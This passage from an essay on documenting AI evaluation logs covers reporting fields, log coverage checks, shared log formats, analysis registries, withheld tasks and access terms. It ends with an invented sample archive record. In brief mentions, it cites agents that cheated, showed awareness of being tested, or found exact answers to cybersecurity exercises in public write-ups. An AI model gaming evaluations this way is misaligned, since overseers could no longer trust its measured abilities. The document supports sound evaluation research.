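- **Reproducibility:** whether a result comes with its temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are) and maximum output length. Results for agents also need the evaluation plan and limits.
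- **Completeness:** how many of the 28 fields have an entry.
- **Provenance:** whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result.
- **Comparability:** whether reports of the same result differ by more than 5%.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of the reproducibility fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agents, the plan and limits were always missing. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

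These figures cover only what reached the database, and evaluators may have recorded more. For example, a paper might give the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. This could also explain the gap between developers and outsiders, because software can copy settings from an outsider's logs but not from a company's blog post. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the live version of the cards, now covers more results and reports that 78% have a missing setting. Reporting hasn't necessarily improved, since the collection and the list of required settings may both have changed.

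The median benchmark had entries for 10.7% of the fields, or about 3 of 28, mostly because 424 of the 635 benchmarks did not yet have a matching card from the separate system that writes benchmark descriptions. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

There is better evidence that missing details matter. Of 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from mismatched names. For example, Reuel and colleagues list "Llama 3.2" with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models, and a record of the exact version would show whether they did.

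Evaluation Cards are more useful for finding and comparing scores than for studying transcripts. They omit decisions made during a run, such as fixes, because Reuel and colleagues leave those to preregistration systems. An archive's owner still has to explain its retries and exclusions somewhere, and could do so in a final report like the one PREP-Eval requires.

### Checking whether the logs cover the question

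Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking, before any labelling, that the logs contain everything the analysis needs. They call this log coverage, and what counts as sufficient depends on the question:

- To find signs of skill in failed runs, the agent's actions and the tool results may be enough.
- To decide whether an agent cheated, the analyst also needs every instruction and restriction the agent received.
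- To link a behaviour to success, the analyst needs the outcome of each run.
- To find grading errors, the analyst needs what the grader saw, its rubric and its decision.

An analyst using the invented archive to study the refusal question would need the full prompts, the tool results and the agent's replies. Tool results matter because signs of a test can appear in an error message, as they did in AgentHarm. The analyst could open a few transcripts per model and count how many contain each part. If one model's transcripts lack tool results, signs of a test will seem rarer for that model. The analyst should then drop the comparison or restrict it to signs in the prompts.

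Someone who has agreed not to look at refusals yet can ask a colleague to do the check, or use a script that reports only which fields are empty. The dataset's owner can run the same script before release, while the missing information may still be recoverable.

A coverage check can't detect runs that are absent altogether, so the owner still has to record retries and deletions.

Dubois and colleagues give an example of a short context description. Its five rows cover the tasks, the model's settings, the agent's tools, the software environment and what the agent knew. They note in one entry that the agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but that nobody had explicitly told them about the evaluation. Anyone studying test awareness would need to know this. For chatbot conversations, Dubois and colleagues would also want to know whether users knew they were being recorded.

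### What shared formats already hold

Software can record many of the ten items automatically. The table compares UK AISI's Inspect logs with Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for results from many sources:

| What to record | Inspect log | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Writing and choice of prompts | Which items ran, but not how anyone wrote or chose them | Source of the data and, optionally, item IDs |
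| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes, but most settings are optional |
| System prompt and tools | Yes, as sent by the evaluation software | Optional |
| Retries and exclusions | Errors, retries and invalidated runs | Errors, and retry settings from some sources |
| Scorer version | Scorer, its settings and the code version | Software version, and the judge model if known |
| Task families | Only as free-form notes | Only as free-form notes |
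| Measured or estimated | Only as free-form notes | Only as free-form notes |
| Known faults | Reasons for invalidated runs and changed scores | Proposed labels for corrected and retracted records |
| Release terms | No dedicated field | No dedicated field for the outputs |

An Inspect log is a good starting point for reusing transcripts. According to UK AISI, it records whether the evaluation code had uncommitted changes and can list settings that someone changed during the run. UK AISI also provides a command that extracts a log's full configuration so that others can rerun the evaluation.

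Inspect's log format doesn't prevent an owner from publishing only some of the logs. When someone retries a failed evaluation, Inspect writes a new file and keeps the old one. An owner who uploads only the files marked "success" leaves the failed runs out of the public record.

Every Eval Ever is much broader, with results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise have to reject most published results, so many fields are empty. Every record names the model, but on average across the 31 source formats, only 27% name the service that ran it and 23% give the temperature. Transcripts are optional, and 71% of the evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

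The database also keeps likely duplicates and leaves it to users to remove them. This is sensible for an archive, because two similar records may be separate runs. But a user who treats each row as an independent result could count the same run twice.

Neither format has a dedicated place for the dataset's original purpose or the reasons for choosing the prompts. Software can't work these out from a run, so a person has to write them down. A plain text file next to the logs would be enough.

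### A list of past analyses

A public list of the analyses already run on the dataset would help later users. Each entry would give the date, the question, the parts of the data used, the number of specifications tried and the result, including null results. A later team could then see which tests belong to the same family as its own and tighten its significance threshold accordingly.

Kirgis and colleagues propose a related measure, a community registry of known problems with each benchmark. Such findings are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media. For example, they learned only after finishing their study of τ-Bench Airline that the group at Amazon had already found many of the same faults. A registry would have saved them work, although the duplicated effort did provide a useful independent check on the Amazon group's findings.

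The dataset's owner could start the list of analyses, but research teams break up and lose funding, so the platform that hosts the files is better placed to keep it long term. Someone would need to check entries and remove spam, as volunteer maintainers do for the records in Every Eval Ever. Every Eval Ever proposes never altering an accepted record. Instead, someone who finds an error adds a corrected version that points to the old one, or marks the old one as retracted and gives a reason. The same rule would suit the list of analyses, because nobody could quietly delete a failed test.

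A list of the tests run on a dataset will be incomplete if anyone can download the files, because people can run tests without reporting them. The host could ask users to enter their question before downloading, which would at least record that they planned a test.

### A withheld portion

The other addition is a set of tasks that the owner withholds from the release so that others can confirm findings on them later. The owner has to choose whole tasks at random and also leave them out of the published summary tables. A custodian then runs each team's registered code on the withheld transcripts and returns the result, under limited-use rules like those in the previous section.

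The custodian should be independent of the original team, whose members have seen the data and may have a view on the answer. A university library, a safety institute or the hosting platform could do the job. Besides storing the data, the custodian has to run strangers' code safely, pay for the scanners and still be operating in five years.

Withholding tasks helps little in a small archive. If the invented archive's owner withheld 10 of the 30 tasks, a test like the one in the sample plan could reliably detect only gaps of about 29 percentage points or more, and everyone else would have a third fewer tasks to explore. In an archive of several hundred tasks, withholding a fifth would limit exploration much less and could support a useful test.

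### The costs of releasing more

**Privacy** is the most serious concern for chatbot data. People paste names, medical details and work documents into conversations, and these remain after usernames are removed. Agent logs can contain passwords and access keys. Dubois and colleagues list removing sensitive information as a normal step in preparing logs, but this can also remove evidence. If the owner deletes every message that mentions a real person, nobody can use the archive to study how models answer questions about real people. Replacing each name with a marker such as "[NAME]" and publishing the replacement rule does less damage.

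Releasing transcripts can also spoil the tasks for future tests. A successful transcript contains a worked solution, which a model may later train on or find online. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that found the exact answers to their exercises in public write-ups. The owner can put the transcripts in a password-protected file and post the password beside it, which keeps out most automated collectors but doesn't stop someone determined to get the text.

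Some archives could be misused, since a transcript in which an agent breaks into a computer or complies with a harmful request may contain usable instructions. Companies may also want to keep their system prompts secret. An owner who can't publish a prompt can still publish a hash of it, which lets later users check whether two runs used the same prompt.

The dataset's owner does the work of recording, but other people get most of the benefit. Batzner and colleagues try to value that benefit by estimating what it would cost to repeat every evaluation in their database. Their more realistic estimates are about $221,000 and $368,000, depending on the model's price, but with a very cheap model and no judge the figure is about $4,000. All three estimates assume that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions. Nobody would want to repeat all 230,000 evaluations, so none of these figures is the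 amount that sharing saves. The stronger argument for sharing is that some runs can't be repeated at all.

Teams can also avoid much of this work by using software that logs settings and retries. They then need to write only a page or two about purpose, prompts and faults. Writing this during the project takes far less time than reconstructing it afterwards.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. A dataset's owner could publish the scores, settings and documentation openly, and release the sensitive transcripts only to approved users who agree not to share them or train models on them. Controlled access would also make the list of past analyses more complete, because the host would know who has the data and what they asked to study.

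The drawback of restricting access is that someone has to decide who gets it. A company could turn away its critics, and an unknown student may wait longer than a famous laboratory. The restrictions also make it harder for readers to check a published result. Written criteria, a deadline for decisions and a host with no stake in the findings would reduce these problems. If the outputs come from ordinary office tasks and contain no personal data, the owner should release everything.

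### A sample record for the invented archive

This record describes the version of the archive used in the sample plan, with 15 security tasks and 15 office tasks. The details are invented, but a real record could be just as short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original purpose | To compare how many tasks four models complete. We did not design the tasks to study refusals or test awareness. |
| Prompts | We wrote the 15 office tasks ourselves. We chose the 15 security tasks from 60 public exercises, keeping only those that at least one model solved in a pilot. |
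| Models and settings | Four models, each with its dated version name, run through its developer's own service from 4 to 9 May 2026. Temperature 1.0, at most 50 messages per run. |
| System prompt and tools | Every transcript includes our full system prompt. Agents had a command line and a file editor. Developers may have added instructions that we cannot see. |
| Retries and exclusions | 1,200 runs started and 1,200 released. We repeated none. A column marks the 228 that crashed, which we scored as failures. |
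| Scorer | A program, with no language model as judge. The release includes the code for versions 1.0 and 1.1. |
| Task families | No two tasks share files or a template, so each task is its own family. Every task has 40 runs. |
| Measured or estimated | The program measured passes and failures. One team member estimated how long each task would take a person, and nobody timed it. |
| Known faults | Version 1.0 of the scorer rejected some correct answers on one office task. Release 1.1 corrects 31 scores and keeps the old values. The prompts of 12 security tasks and 3 office tasks contain signs of a test. |
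| Release terms | Anyone may download the scores, settings and office transcripts. The host approves requests for the security transcripts, which include working attacks. Users may not train models on any transcript. |
| Past analyses | Our comparison of pass rates, and another team's study of spelling mistakes. The host keeps the list and accepts new entries. |
| Withheld portion | None, because 30 tasks are too few to divide. |
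| Maintenance | We will correct errors until May 2028. After that, the host will add reported faults to this record without changing the files. |
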